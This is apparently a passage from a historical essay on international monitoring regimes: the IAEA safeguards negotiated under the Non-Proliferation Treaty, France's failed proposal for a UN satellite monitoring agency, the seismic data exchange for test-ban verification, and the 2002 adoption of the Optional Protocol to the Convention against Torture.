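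In New York the co-chairs asked the Assembly to endorse the treaty as it stood. *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), a note from the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, found that the most important resistance came from African states, which were angry at the great powers' attitude to South West Africa, now Namibia. Most of them wanted to postpone the decision until after a conference of non-nuclear states that summer.

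The sponsors made concessions instead. On 28 May they changed the resolution's verb from "endorses" the treaty to "commends" it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968). On 31 May the superpowers amended the treaty. They added language on disarmament and the use of force to the preamble, promised exchanges of nuclear equipment and materials as well as information, and strengthened the article on peaceful nuclear explosions. The French note described these concessions as "more apparent than real" and said they gave delegations under strong American and Soviet pressure a pretext for agreeing. France was staying outside the treaty and had reason to criticise it, but the changes did leave Article III as it was.

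Some governments accepted an imperfect text for a better reason than pressure. Sudan's delegate said he would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' own arsenals. He supported the treaty anyway, because more countries were becoming able to build a bomb and delay might leave the world with "nothing at all".

The committee approved the resolution on 10 June by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. Two days later the Assembly adopted it by 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. France abstained but promised to behave exactly like the states that joined the treaty.

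| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the nuclear powers' peaceful activities, introduced gradually | Sweden | Refused |
| A role for Euratom in inspection | Its five non-nuclear members | Members may negotiate with the IAEA as a group |
| An end to the nuclear arms race | Brazil, India, Romania | A duty to negotiate "in good faith", with no timetable |
| Commitments on peaceful uses and disarmament talks in the articles, not only the preamble | Mexico | Largely granted |
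| Security guarantees for non-nuclear states | Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), India, Nigeria, Romania | None in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |
| The right to develop peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil, India | Refused, with a promise of access to the benefits through the nuclear powers |
| A treaty of limited duration | Italy | 25 years, followed by a conference on extending it |

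Not every refusal was self-serving. A peaceful nuclear explosive is technically much the same as a bomb, and Sudan's delegate pointed out that inspection would not solve this. A country could develop explosives under inspection and then use its legal right to withdraw from the treaty.

### The voluntary offers

In December 1967 the United States and the United Kingdom responded to the complaint about unequal inspection by voluntarily offering to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. The offers would take effect once the treaty's safeguards were in force. France, the Soviet Union and China later made similar offers, and the resulting agreements with all five countries were in force by 1989.

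The offers were mainly a response to West Germany and Japan, industrial competitors that feared inspectors would disrupt their plants or leak commercial secrets while American and British companies faced neither risk. Under the offers, companies in the nuclear-weapon states might have to accept inspectors too.

The offers fell well short of the obligation that non-nuclear states accepted. A nuclear-weapon state decides which facilities to put on its list and can remove them. The IAEA may inspect anything on the list but has usually chosen only a few sites, because its inspectors have more useful work elsewhere. The best argument for the original exemption is also that inspectors are more useful elsewhere. Inspection under the treaty verifies a promise not to turn civil material into weapons, which the nuclear powers had not made. Inspecting an American power reactor would show little about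 American weapons, since the government could legally make them at another site. Sweden's gradual plan would still have accustomed the nuclear powers to inspectors, which any later agreement to stop producing weapons material would need.

### Turning one article into an inspection system

The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article III set out the purpose of the inspections but gave little detail on how to carry them out, so the IAEA's governing board set up a committee, open to all IAEA members, to write a model agreement. By the treaty's first anniversary, 63 non-nuclear states had ratified it, according to the IAEA (1971), and each would need an agreement with the agency.

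The committee finished in 1971 after 82 sessions. The board told the agency's Director General to negotiate on the basis of its text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The resulting system works much like a financial audit:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about its facilities.
2. It divides the facilities into accounting areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one.
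3. It periodically measures what is there and reports the result.
4. Inspectors check the records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure that nobody has moved material between visits.

For each area, the calculation is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it measures 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may be only measurement error, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than such error would explain. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that handles 800 kg a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 8 kg, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

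The model agreement caps routine inspection. For a large plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is roughly the kilograms of plutonium it holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and a plant with four times as much plutonium (1,600 kg) can receive only twice as many, up to 1,200.

Routine inspectors may normally go only to agreed "strategic points" in a facility, usually after giving notice. If the IAEA finds its information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection with wider access, but it must consult the state first. It needs a board decision and the agreement of the states directly concerned to publish even summarised information about a state's nuclear material, so the public learns much less from nuclear inspectors than from a UN commission of inquiry.

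Other countries were responsible for some of these limits. The treaty's preamble already included the principle of monitoring material at strategic points, and the Americans added a reference to it in Article III at the suggestion of West Germany, which had a large civil nuclear industry that inspectors would visit. Developing countries won a financial concession in the committee, and the IAEA reported that in practice their contributions to the cost of safeguards stayed at the 1971 level.

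Before the treaty, the IAEA inspected some facilities, usually because a supplier of fuel or equipment required it. According to *International Safeguards*, a set of course notes, this older system covered only particular sites and materials, but it allowed more intensive inspection and did not confine inspectors mainly to strategic points. The treaty's system covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material but put tighter limits on how closely inspectors could examine it.

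The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years (1997)* recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people asked whether inspectors would have noticed misuse of the reactor in time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers from the Security Council uncovered a secret weapons programme. The agreements covered undeclared material in principle, but in practice the IAEA had concentrated on checking what governments declared. Mayhew (2023) describes how the IAEA's staff responded in October 1991 with proposals that included reaffirming the agency's right to special inspections.

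### Did the superpowers capture Ireland's idea?

There is a good case that the superpowers shaped the treaty's inspection rules to suit themselves. The Irish draft of November 1961 would have had all states facilitate inspection, but the treaty that came out of Geneva exempted the superpowers that drafted it. The American and Soviet co-chairs controlled the text, sent it to the UN General Assembly without the committee's endorsement, and changed nothing about inspection when other states could vote on it. De Palma, an American negotiator, recognised the double standard at the time, as his remark to his Soviet colleague shows.

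But Ireland had invited the nuclear powers to write the treaty and was ready, at least briefly, to exempt them from inspection. O'Driscoll finds that in 1968 Aiken thought every state should sign once the superpowers agreed, and opposed delaying the treaty to settle finer points. The records also show that the superpowers argued for more inspection of West Germany and Italy than those governments wanted. Article III might well have been weaker if the states with the most advanced civil nuclear industries had decided its terms.

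It is harder to say whether there would have been inspections without the superpowers. Some already existed, and in 1967 Latin American states showed that smaller states could bind themselves, by concluding a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from their region and required members to accept IAEA safeguards. But smaller states needed both superpowers to bring in West Germany, which depended on Washington for its security and was the country whose nuclear status Moscow cared about most, according to the French note. The Soviet Union, however, would not accept inspectors at home.

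The exemption was probably due more to Soviet refusal than to any American objection to inspecting civil plants, since Washington was prepared to allow such inspections on its own terms. But the American files on this question are much fuller than the Soviet ones, and they naturally present the Soviet Union as the obstacle. They also do not show that Washington would have accepted a binding duty instead of an offer it could limit.

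States that could build a bomb had more influence than the rest, because the treaty would achieve little without them. The French ministry noted that 62 states had signed by 10 July 1968, but that these included none of the non-nuclear states that could have made nuclear weapons quickly. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, after Euratom had its agreement with the IAEA. India had asked for limits on the nuclear powers and obtained only a promise of negotiations. It never joined, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

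## France's plan for an international satellite agency

In May 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, a UN body that would use satellite images to check whether states were keeping their arms agreements. At the time only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough for the work. Most governments that gave an opinion liked the idea, and in 1981 a group of UN experts reported that international law allowed it. The UN did not create the agency, although the superpowers never defeated the plan in a vote.

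### Two countries with the pictures

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union called American reconnaissance satellites illegal and campaigned against them at the UN, according to *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), a book that argues for an international agency. The United States answered that no country owns outer space, so observing from orbit was like observing from the high seas. It also privately briefed allied leaders on what its satellites could do, and they supported it in UN debates. The Soviet complaints stopped in September 1963. Moscow probably had its own reconnaissance satellites by then, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered in July to show satellite photographs to Belgium's foreign minister.

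From 1972 the two countries relied on these satellites to verify their arms agreements with each other, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Other governments depended on what Washington or Moscow chose to tell them. Inga Thorsson, a senior Swedish disarmament official, said in 1982 that smaller nations could not accept this monopoly. The monopoly also gave the superpowers leverage over any new monitoring body, because an agency without pictures would have nothing to examine. An AI audit body would similarly have little to test if companies refused it access to their models.

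France had no reconnaissance satellites, so for this proposal it was in much the same position as Sweden or India, even though it had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council. Its veto there could only block decisions. In *European satellite surveillance urged by France's CNES head* (1981), Hubert Curien, who ran the French space agency, said that the superpowers no longer had a monopoly on high-quality surveillance. France was then building a civilian observation satellite called SPOT and planned a military version. It may have hoped that an international agency would buy French technology, but this is a guess.

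### What France proposed

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing presented the idea at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. He said disarmament should proceed "under the control of all and for the benefit of all", in the words quoted by Dupuy, in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*. A few days later the French government (1978) submitted a memorandum with the details. The agency would grow in three stages:

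1. It would open a centre to interpret pictures supplied by states that had satellites.
2. It would build ground stations to receive data directly from those states' satellites.
3. It would acquire satellites of its own.

Members would pay compulsory contributions, as they do to the UN, and states could add voluntary ones. The agency could also charge states that used it to monitor a treaty.

For treaties already in force, the agency would identify which ones satellites could help verify and offer its services, but it would start work only if all the parties accepted. For future treaties, it would draft standard clauses that negotiators could include. A state that suspected a violation, or felt threatened by another state's conduct, could request an investigation, but the agency would need the consent of the state under suspicion. The Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto, could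 also order an investigation.

These cautious terms would have given the agency less freedom than its two main suppliers, the superpowers, which photographed other countries every day without asking permission. France presumably hoped this would reassure them. It also proposed the expert study itself, before anyone else could demand one.

### What the experts found

In December 1978 the Assembly asked for the study by 121 votes to none, with 18 abstentions, including the United States and the Soviet bloc. Hubert Bortzmeyer of the French space agency chaired the group of experts, who came from countries such as Italy, Romania, Tunisia, India and Indonesia, but not from either superpower.

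The group's preliminary conclusions appeared in October 1979 as the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security*. According to these conclusions, the agency would need two kinds of pictures. Some had to show details of about 3 to 5 metres, enough to find large weapons and military facilities over a wide area. Others had to show details of about half a metre, enough to describe most types of weapon. A fighter aircraft 15 metres long would be about 3 to 5 dots long in the first kind of picture and about 30 dots long in the second.

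| Source or requirement | Smallest detail | Dots along the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat, US civilian satellite, 1972 | 80 m | Less than 1 |
| SPOT, French civilian satellite, 1986 | 10 m | 1 or 2 |
| Experts' requirement for wide areas | 3–5 m | 3 to 5 |
| Ikonos, US commercial satellite, 1999 | 1 m | 15 |
| Experts' requirement for close inspection | 0.5 m | 30 |

In 1979, civilian satellites could not do the monitoring the agency would need. The experts expected them to improve enough to survey wide areas, but only a few national systems could supply more detailed images.

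They also acknowledged that no satellite could check the 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed, and that satellites could only supplement the IAEA's inspectors in verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They thought satellites were more promising for watching crises, such as troops gathering at a border, provided that the agency could move its satellites and make decisions quickly.

The group called the gradual approach "technically feasible" and recommended a longer study. By January 1980, a French account in *The French touch on disarmament* (The Christian Science Monitor) had changed this to a finding that the project was "desirable and feasible".

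The full report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), was 120 pages long. Its main legal finding, which Dorn quotes, was that "no provision in international law, including space law" prohibited an intergovernmental organisation from monitoring by satellite. The 1979 group had suggested that parties to older multilateral treaties might need to add a protocol if the existing verification clauses did not cover satellites. It had also asked for a separate cost estimate for each stage. It saw the stages as a way to limit spending, because states could set up the interpretation centre without committing to buy satellites.

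### The American objections

In 1978, the American ambassador called the proposal premature, costly, ill-suited and controversial. The United States gave a fuller reply in April 1979, which appears with those of 37 other governments in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), a document with the same title as the experts' report. The United States said the agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future". Among the other 37 governments, only Cuba was similarly negative.

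The reply's best argument was that the agency would struggle to make decisions. Somebody would have to decide which places to photograph, what the pictures meant and who could see them. States would not leave this to the staff, so it would fall to a council of members. According to the reply, consensus in the council "would lead quickly to paralysis", while many states would refuse to be outvoted on their own security. Britain was friendlier to the plan but raised many of the same questions. France had no good answer to them in 1978 because the memorandum left the decision rules for later.

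The reply also warned of an international body "passing judgement in a potentially politicized way" on whether states were keeping their promises. This fear was reasonable, but France had proposed an agency to collect, process and distribute information, and had not clearly asked for it to judge compliance. A narrower mandate could have addressed much of the objection.

The arguments about mistaken readings were more even. The United States pointed out that interpreting satellite pictures takes long experience and often depends on other intelligence, which the agency would lack. The experts agreed that pictures would often need supplementing. Austria replied, in effect, that national analysts make mistakes too. A government in a crisis might expect the worst of its adversary, misread a picture and start a war, and a second, independent reading could prevent that. Later events gave Austria's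 point some support. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, showed the Security Council satellite pictures of what he called active chemical weapons bunkers in Iraq. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

Washington argued that states would not hand over raw pictures, because these could reveal what their satellites were able to see and help others hide violations. It concluded that an agency without satellites was unrealistic, and that one with its own satellites would be too expensive, at a cost "possibly equal to the entire present United Nations budget", which was then a little over $500 million a year. The secrecy argument was circular as a case against the agency, because the United States was itself choosing to withhold its pictures. Secrecy was still a real concern for the United States, which had not officially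 acknowledged its photographic satellites until October 1978, when President Carter mentioned them in a speech.

The first stage needed only an office, computers and analysts, so cost was a weak objection to it, though a fair one to the third stage. But the first-stage office would have been of little use unless someone supplied it with satellite images.

The United States also argued that the parties to each agreement could verify it best themselves. The agency would have duplicated the superpowers' own work in verifying a treaty between the two of them. But the American argument was weakest for a treaty with a hundred members, because nearly all of them would have had no satellites for checking compliance, as the Netherlands pointed out in its reply.

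### The Soviet objections

The Soviet Union sent no reply in 1979, and its position is harder to reconstruct. Dorn reports that when it voted against the plan in 1982, it argued that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament and that the agency's legal status was still unclear. Cuba had raised a similar objection in 1979, writing to the UN that the project "could lead to delays in the adoption of more effective measures".

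The complaint had some basis. France had tied part of the agency's work to treaties, but the agency could also have investigated crises that no treaty covered. Canada, which supported the study, also thought that states should establish what the agency would do before creating it. The doubt about legal status was less convincing, because the experts had dealt with that question at length a year earlier.

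Both superpowers had an obvious interest in remaining the only countries with satellite images, but neither government's public statements prove that this was the real reason for their objections. There is some indirect evidence in the Soviet case. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the country became much more willing to accept international inspection, and Ushioda's *Satellite-Based Multilateral Arms Control Verification Schemes and International Law* (1992) lists a "resurrected" satellite agency among the Soviet proposals that followed, so the earlier legal doubts had evidently been negotiable.

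### How a favourable study ended the plan

The experts made sure to finish in time for the Assembly's second special session on disarmament in the summer of 1982, but the session held no formal discussion of the agency. Dorn writes that the superpowers apparently blocked attempts to raise it at a UN space conference that August.

France then went back to the regular Assembly and asked only for a report from the Secretary-General on practical arrangements for carrying out the study's conclusions about the agency's institutions. The resolution passed in December 1982 by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies, which had abstained on the two resolutions asking for studies, now voted against, and the United States abstained again. In October 1983 the Secretary-General reported that the Assembly "would have to decide upon a process and a legal framework" if it wanted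 an agency. The Assembly did not formally consider the proposal again in the next few years.

The plan had more votes in 1982 than in 1978 but was further from becoming an agency, partly because voting for a study did not commit governments to anything. In their 1979 replies, Kuwait and Qatar reserved their final view until the experts had reported, and Mexico made its support conditional on the results. India said it would join an agency if one existed, but no government offered money.

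The study also answered the easier questions of what satellites could see and what the law allowed, but its experts could not make Washington or Moscow supply pictures. Japan had written in 1979 that the agreement of the states that could launch satellites was "essential", and several other supporters wanted those states' cooperation. The superpowers still objected once the report was complete, so these governments could not proceed, although they had no further reason to wait.

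Meanwhile, the plan's supporters gradually turned to other designs. The Netherlands had welcomed the French plan in 1979, but it told the 1982 session that the plan could cause "serious political and practical problems" in the short term. It preferred a general disarmament organisation. Japan suggested starting with a small unit inside the UN secretariat. In 1985 Canada won unanimous support for a resolution on "verification in all its aspects", which asked governments for their views again. The proposed High Commissioner for Human Rights had likewise become one option among several during the 1970s.

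France was partly responsible for the delay, since it had asked for the experts, who took three years. It was also losing interest in a UN solution. In 1984 President François Mitterrand, who had succeeded Giscard, proposed a European space community with a possible surveillance role, and France discussed a joint reconnaissance satellite with West Germany.

The study was at most part of the reason the plan failed. Without it, France would probably have faced the same two opponents with only a speech and a memorandum to support its proposal. A study helps most when people doubt that a proposal will work, but the United States mainly objected to creating the agency at all.

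### Sweden's seismic experts

A different group of experts, working over roughly the same period, had much better results. In July 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data. The exchange was meant to help detect underground nuclear tests, which shake the ground much as earthquakes do. The conference had succeeded the Eighteen-Nation Committee that worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still had American and Soviet co-chairs and a consensus rule.

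Smaller states could detect large explosions abroad because the seismic waves travel through the whole planet. Sweden could record Soviet and American tests with instruments on its own territory, without launching anything or asking either superpower for data. Many countries already ran seismic stations to study earthquakes.

The group also had a narrow mandate to design a system for exchanging data, without judging whether that system would be good enough to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments that disagreed about a ban could therefore let their scientists work together, and American and Soviet scientists both took part.

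The scientists then tested the system. In late 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements from their stations, such as each wave's arrival time and strength. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the waves, which make it easier to tell an earthquake from an explosion. In 1995 the group began a third trial with a prototype data centre near Washington. Each trial exposed practical problems that the participants could correct without waiting for a diplomatic decision.

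Much of the seismic monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was already working when governments finally negotiated the treaty. The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect seismic waves, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. Most of the network now operates and sends data to a centre in Vienna. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has not entered into force.

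The comparison is a little unfair to France. Seismologists had shared data for decades, whereas satellite pictures were among the most closely guarded secrets of the Cold War. The seismic group also worked for almost eighteen years before states began negotiating the treaty, and its system might have remained an exercise if the Cold War had not ended. But the participants owned the instruments, so they could improve their system in the meantime. France's supporters could have trained analysts and written procedures, but they had no suitable pictures to practise on.

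### Pictures for sale

Commercial sales ended the superpowers' monopoly on detailed satellite images. Images from SPOT, launched in 1986, were sold commercially, including some of the damaged Chernobyl reactor that spring. Ikonos, launched in 1999, gave the public access to images showing details about one metre across. Commercial satellites now show details of about 30 centimetres, finer than the experts of 1979 thought necessary for close inspection.

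Some people saw an opportunity to revive the French plan. *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (Hashimoto, 1994) proposed a new agency that would use both civilian and military satellites. Instead, several organisations began analysing satellite pictures themselves, which was closer to the first stage of France's plan. In 1993 the Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a centre in Spain to interpret satellite pictures, and the European Union later took it over. A report for SKI, Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, set out how a unit at the IAEA could buy and analyse commercial pictures, and the IAEA now routinely uses them to prepare inspections and look for undeclared sites. The UN has its own satellite analysis centre, UNOSAT, which mostly supports humanitarian work but also assesses war damage.

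People outside government can do some of this work too. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. China had not announced the silos, and no treaty required it to. In 1978, only an intelligence service could have made such a discovery, and might well have kept it secret.

Buying pictures does not settle the questions about decision-making that the United States raised in 1979. Independent analysts choose their own targets, can disagree about what they see, and have no official standing to ask a government for an explanation. Access is not guaranteed either. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of Afghanistan while it was bombing the country, and in March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial pictures it had been supplying. Onoda and Rama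 (2007), in *Satellite Data Dissemination Policy and International Security*, argued that the growth of the commercial industry made rules on sharing data more necessary.

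## Prison visits to prevent torture: Costa Rica's protocol

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture is a treaty that lets independent inspectors visit prisons, police stations and other places where governments hold people. Costa Rica first proposed it in 1980, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2002. Cuba, the United States and Japan each tried and failed that year to postpone or reopen the text. More than 90 states have since joined, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Japan, so the protocol is a good test of how a monitoring body fares without major powers.

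### A banker's plan and ten years of talks

The idea came from Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker who spent his retirement looking for ways to prevent torture. He admired the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war and political prisoners, and wanted similar visits everywhere in peacetime. In 1977 he founded a campaign group, now called the Association for the Prevention of Torture. The fullest history of what followed is in *Optional Protocol to the United Nations Convention against Torture* (2005), a manual for the treaty's supporters by the association and the Inter-American Institute for Human Rights.

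Governments were already negotiating the Convention against Torture, which requires its members to make torture a crime and report to a committee of experts. Some were reluctant to accept even those duties and would probably have resisted compulsory prison visits. Niall MacDermot of the International Commission of Jurists therefore suggested putting the visits in an optional protocol, a separate treaty that members of the convention could choose whether to join. Costa Rica submitted a draft in March 1980 but asked the UN to set it aside until the convention was complete, which took until 1984.

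While they waited, supporters tried the idea in individual regions. European governments agreed in 1987 to let a committee visit any place of detention in their countries, and it made its first visit in 1990. A similar plan for the Americas failed, partly over money. Costa Rica submitted a new draft to the UN in January 1991, and in March 1992 the Commission on Human Rights set up a working group to negotiate it. Any state could take part, and the group had no deadline.

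The group met ten times between October 1992 and January 2002, always chaired by a Costa Rican. Delegates disagreed about whether inspectors could enter any place without asking each time, whether a government could refuse a visit in an emergency, and who would pay. China proposed an article on national legislation, which raised the question of whether a country's own laws could limit the inspectors. According to the manual, opponents revived settled questions to exhaust everyone else. Gautier's association took part in the talks as a campaigner, so this is one side's inference about the other's motives, but the articles on access did remain unresolved from 1996 to 1999.

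Two drafts ended the deadlock in 2001. Mexico, with support from Latin American and Caribbean states, proposed that every member create its own national visiting body. Sweden, on behalf of the European Union, proposed keeping an international body as the main one while also allowing national ones. Mexico's plan addressed a practical problem with the original draft, which relied on a few international experts who could visit each country only rarely. Some campaigners worried that governments would set up compliant national bodies and use them to weaken the international one.

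At the last session, in January 2002, the United States submitted its own draft. It dropped the new international body and let the convention's existing committee make visits, but only with the state's prior consent. The group did not discuss this draft. The chair, Elizabeth Odio Benito, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, wrote a compromise combining elements of the Mexican and Swedish drafts. Some governments wanted another session to work on this text, but Costa Rica decided not to ask for one and took it to the Commission.

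### What the inspectors can do

The chair's text created the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which began with ten independent experts and grew to 25 after the fiftieth ratification. A state that joins the protocol consents to visits in advance. The Subcommittee tells a government when a delegation will come to the country, but the delegation chooses which places to enter and can arrive at them unannounced. Besides prisons, it can visit police cells, psychiatric hospitals, migrant detention centres and unofficial sites. Its members can see the whole building, read the records and interview detainees in private. A government can object to a visit to a particular place only for urgent reasons, such as national defence or serious disorder there, and only temporarily.

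The Subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence, on the theory that officials will admit problems more readily if they won't be publicly embarrassed. It publishes the report if the government asks, and may do so if the government releases part of it. If a government refuses to cooperate, the convention's committee can publish the report or make a public statement.

Each member must also set up or designate at least one national visiting body, called a national preventive mechanism, within a year of joining. These bodies have similar rights of access, and the state must publish their annual reports. The protocol allows no reservations, which are declarations exempting a state from particular clauses. But a new member can postpone either the international visits or the national body, though not both, for up to five years.

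### The votes of 2002

The text had to pass through four UN bodies, and opponents tried to stop or change it in the first three.

| Body and date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Human Rights, 22 April | Take no action (Cuba) | 21 | 28 | 4 |
| | Approve the text | 29 | 10 | 14 |
| Economic and Social Council, 24 July | Reopen negotiations (United States) | 15 | 29 | 8 |
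| | Approve the text | 35 | 8 | 10 |
| Third Committee, 7 November | Wait 24 hours (Japan) | 12 | 85 | 43 |
| | Make only members pay (United States) | 11 | 98 | 37 |
| | Approve the text | 104 | 8 | 37 |
| General Assembly, 18 December | Adopt the text | 127 | 4 | 42 |

The United States did not have a seat on the Commission that year, and Cuba led the opposition. Cuba first proposed giving the working group another year. When Costa Rica questioned whether this was an amendment, Cuba moved that the Commission take no action, a motion that states had previously used to stop resolutions about individual countries. Jimenez, a lawyer who had represented a non-governmental organisation at the talks, reports in *Are Asian States Ready to Prevent Torture?* (2003) that the Asian members voted for the motion as a bloc. The motion failed, but it would have passed if four of its opponents had changed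 sides, and no later attempt came so close. European and Latin American members then supplied most of the votes for the text, while China, Cuba, Japan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea were among those that voted against it.

In the Economic and Social Council, the American motion attracted an unusual group of supporters. According to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Provisional summary record of the 38th meeting* (2002), Australia, Japan and India voted for it, along with China, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Libya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, Sudan and Uganda. Britain, France and Germany, all American allies, voted against it. The eight votes against the text itself all came from states that had backed the motion: Australia, China, Cuba, Egypt, Japan, Libya, Nigeria and Sudan. The United States, Russia and India abstained. South Korea had opposed the text in April but now voted for it, partly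 because so many like-minded governments wanted it.

By November the text had 86 co-sponsors. Japan asked the Third Committee for a day's delay because delegations had received the cost estimates only two hours earlier. Norway's delegate answered that everyone had known about the budget question for ten years, and that it was surprising that two of the world's richest countries were putting up obstacles. China, Cuba, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Syria, the United States and Vietnam voted against the text, according to the United Nations' *Social Committee Text Provides for ‘Regular Visits’*.

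Of those eight, only the United States and Nigeria voted against the protocol again in the Assembly six weeks later, and the Marshall Islands and Palau joined them. Israel voted in favour and the other five abstained. They may have seen little point in voting publicly against a treaty on torture that was going to pass anyway.

### What the United States objected to

The American delegation condemned torture and pointed out that the United States was the largest donor to the UN fund for its victims. On procedure, it argued that human rights treaties should have everyone's agreement. In the Commission, 29 members had voted for the text and 24 had voted against it or abstained, and the delegation predicted that too few countries would join. In November, Singapore asked what practical benefit a protocol would have without consensus.

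Costa Rica said that it too would have preferred consensus, but that ten years of talks had produced the best agreement available. Mexico's delegate saw no evidence in those years of a real will to negotiate. States had also set a recent precedent for voting when they adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court that way in 1998. Campaign groups argued that insisting on consensus produces texts that mainly reflect the views of the most restrictive governments.

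Federalism was a more substantial problem. RFE/RL (2002) reported that the US government objected to international inspections of state prisons without the approval of state governments. The protocol applied to every part of a federal country, and exempting state prisons and local jails would have excluded roughly nine in ten American prisoners. Since 1920, the US Supreme Court has allowed treaties to govern matters normally left to the states, so the difficulty was probably more political than legal. It was still real, because the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority.

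The delegation also told the Council that parts of the text conflicted with the US Constitution's limits on searches and seizures, but did not explain the conflict at the meeting. A government can normally let inspectors into buildings it runs, although privately run prisons and prisoners' medical records might raise harder questions. Rory Mungoven of Human Rights Watch told RFE/RL that the text already addressed worries about intrusion, because governments would be consulted, notified of visits and given confidential reports.

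The simplest reply to both constitutional objections was that no state had to join, but this did not answer the objection about money. The UN's regular budget would pay for the Subcommittee, so the United States would pay its usual share even if it did not join. The United States called this unfair and complained that, after repeatedly requesting a full cost analysis, it had received only a brief note on the day of the November vote. Japan and Egypt also objected to making non-members pay.

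Canada replied that the regular budget already supported the main human rights treaties, and that this made it easier for poor countries to join. Supporters could also point to the committees on torture and on racial discrimination. Both had originally depended on payments from their member countries, and they ran so short of money that the Assembly agreed in the early 1990s to move them to the regular budget.

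The United States made two criticisms of the inspectors' powers that seem to conflict. In July its delegate called the system "overly intrusive". In November the delegation complained that the Subcommittee's effectiveness was in doubt because it could not make targeted visits and could make only minimal follow-up visits. The two complaints can be consistent, since inspectors working through a list of countries might enter every cell in one while torture went on in another. But the American draft of January 2002 would have required a government's consent for every visit, so it would hardly have been more effective.

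### Reopening a finished text

In July the United States proposed that the Assembly set up another working group to continue considering the protocol, rather than reject it. Costa Rica's delegate called this "a death sentence", and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the motion's only purpose was to delay adoption. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *ECOSOC Adoption of New Torture Protocol Welcomed* (2002), campaign groups likewise accused the United States of trying to block the text by reopening it.

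Reopening a finished text can do more damage than postponing a vote on it. Each side gave something up to get something else, so if one government can renegotiate the clause it dislikes, the others have less reason to keep their own concessions, and the sponsors may have to bargain for everything again. Switzerland's observer warned the Council that more negotiations could destroy the text's "fragile balance". But a request to reopen the text sounds reasonable, and a government can support it while claiming to favour the treaty.

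There was a fair argument for more time, because although the talks had lasted ten years, the proposal to combine national and international bodies dated only from 2001, and the chair presented her own text at the final session. Australia said the working group had not considered that text in enough detail, and Japan wanted to go through it paragraph by paragraph. Australia also objected to giving the Subcommittee an unrestricted right to visit any place of detention, as the text did, and wanted to accept visits only as required.

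Under the terms of the motion, the new group would probably not have finished soon. The United Nations' *Following Vote, Economic and Social Council Recommends General Assembly Adoption* (2002) gives the full wording. The group would report when it had "completed its further consideration", with no date set, and would have to cover its costs from existing resources. It would meet during the Assembly's regular session and, under a last-minute addition by the United States, only "on an as-available basis", presumably when rooms and interpreters were free. The Council's secretary pointed out that this would need an exception to a rule against such meetings during the main part of the session.

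Of the 15 states that voted for the motion, only Australia and Nigeria have since joined the protocol, which also gives some indication of the supporters' intentions. The other 13 might have joined a different version. For the United States, the draft of January 2002 shows that such a version would have created no new body and allowed no visits without consent. More talks on those terms would have removed most of what Costa Rica wanted, even if they had ended in a treaty.

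This is good evidence that the motion would have badly damaged the protocol, but it does not fully explain why the United States opposed a treaty it was free to ignore. One possible reason is that it was holding suspected members of Al-Qaeda and the Taliban at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. On 1 August 2002, eight days after the Council's vote, the US Justice Department secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully use waterboarding and other harsh methods on a prisoner. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that the diplomats in New York knew about the programme or had instructions to protect it. The objections to cost and to inspecting state prisons could have led to the same votes.

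### Working without the major powers

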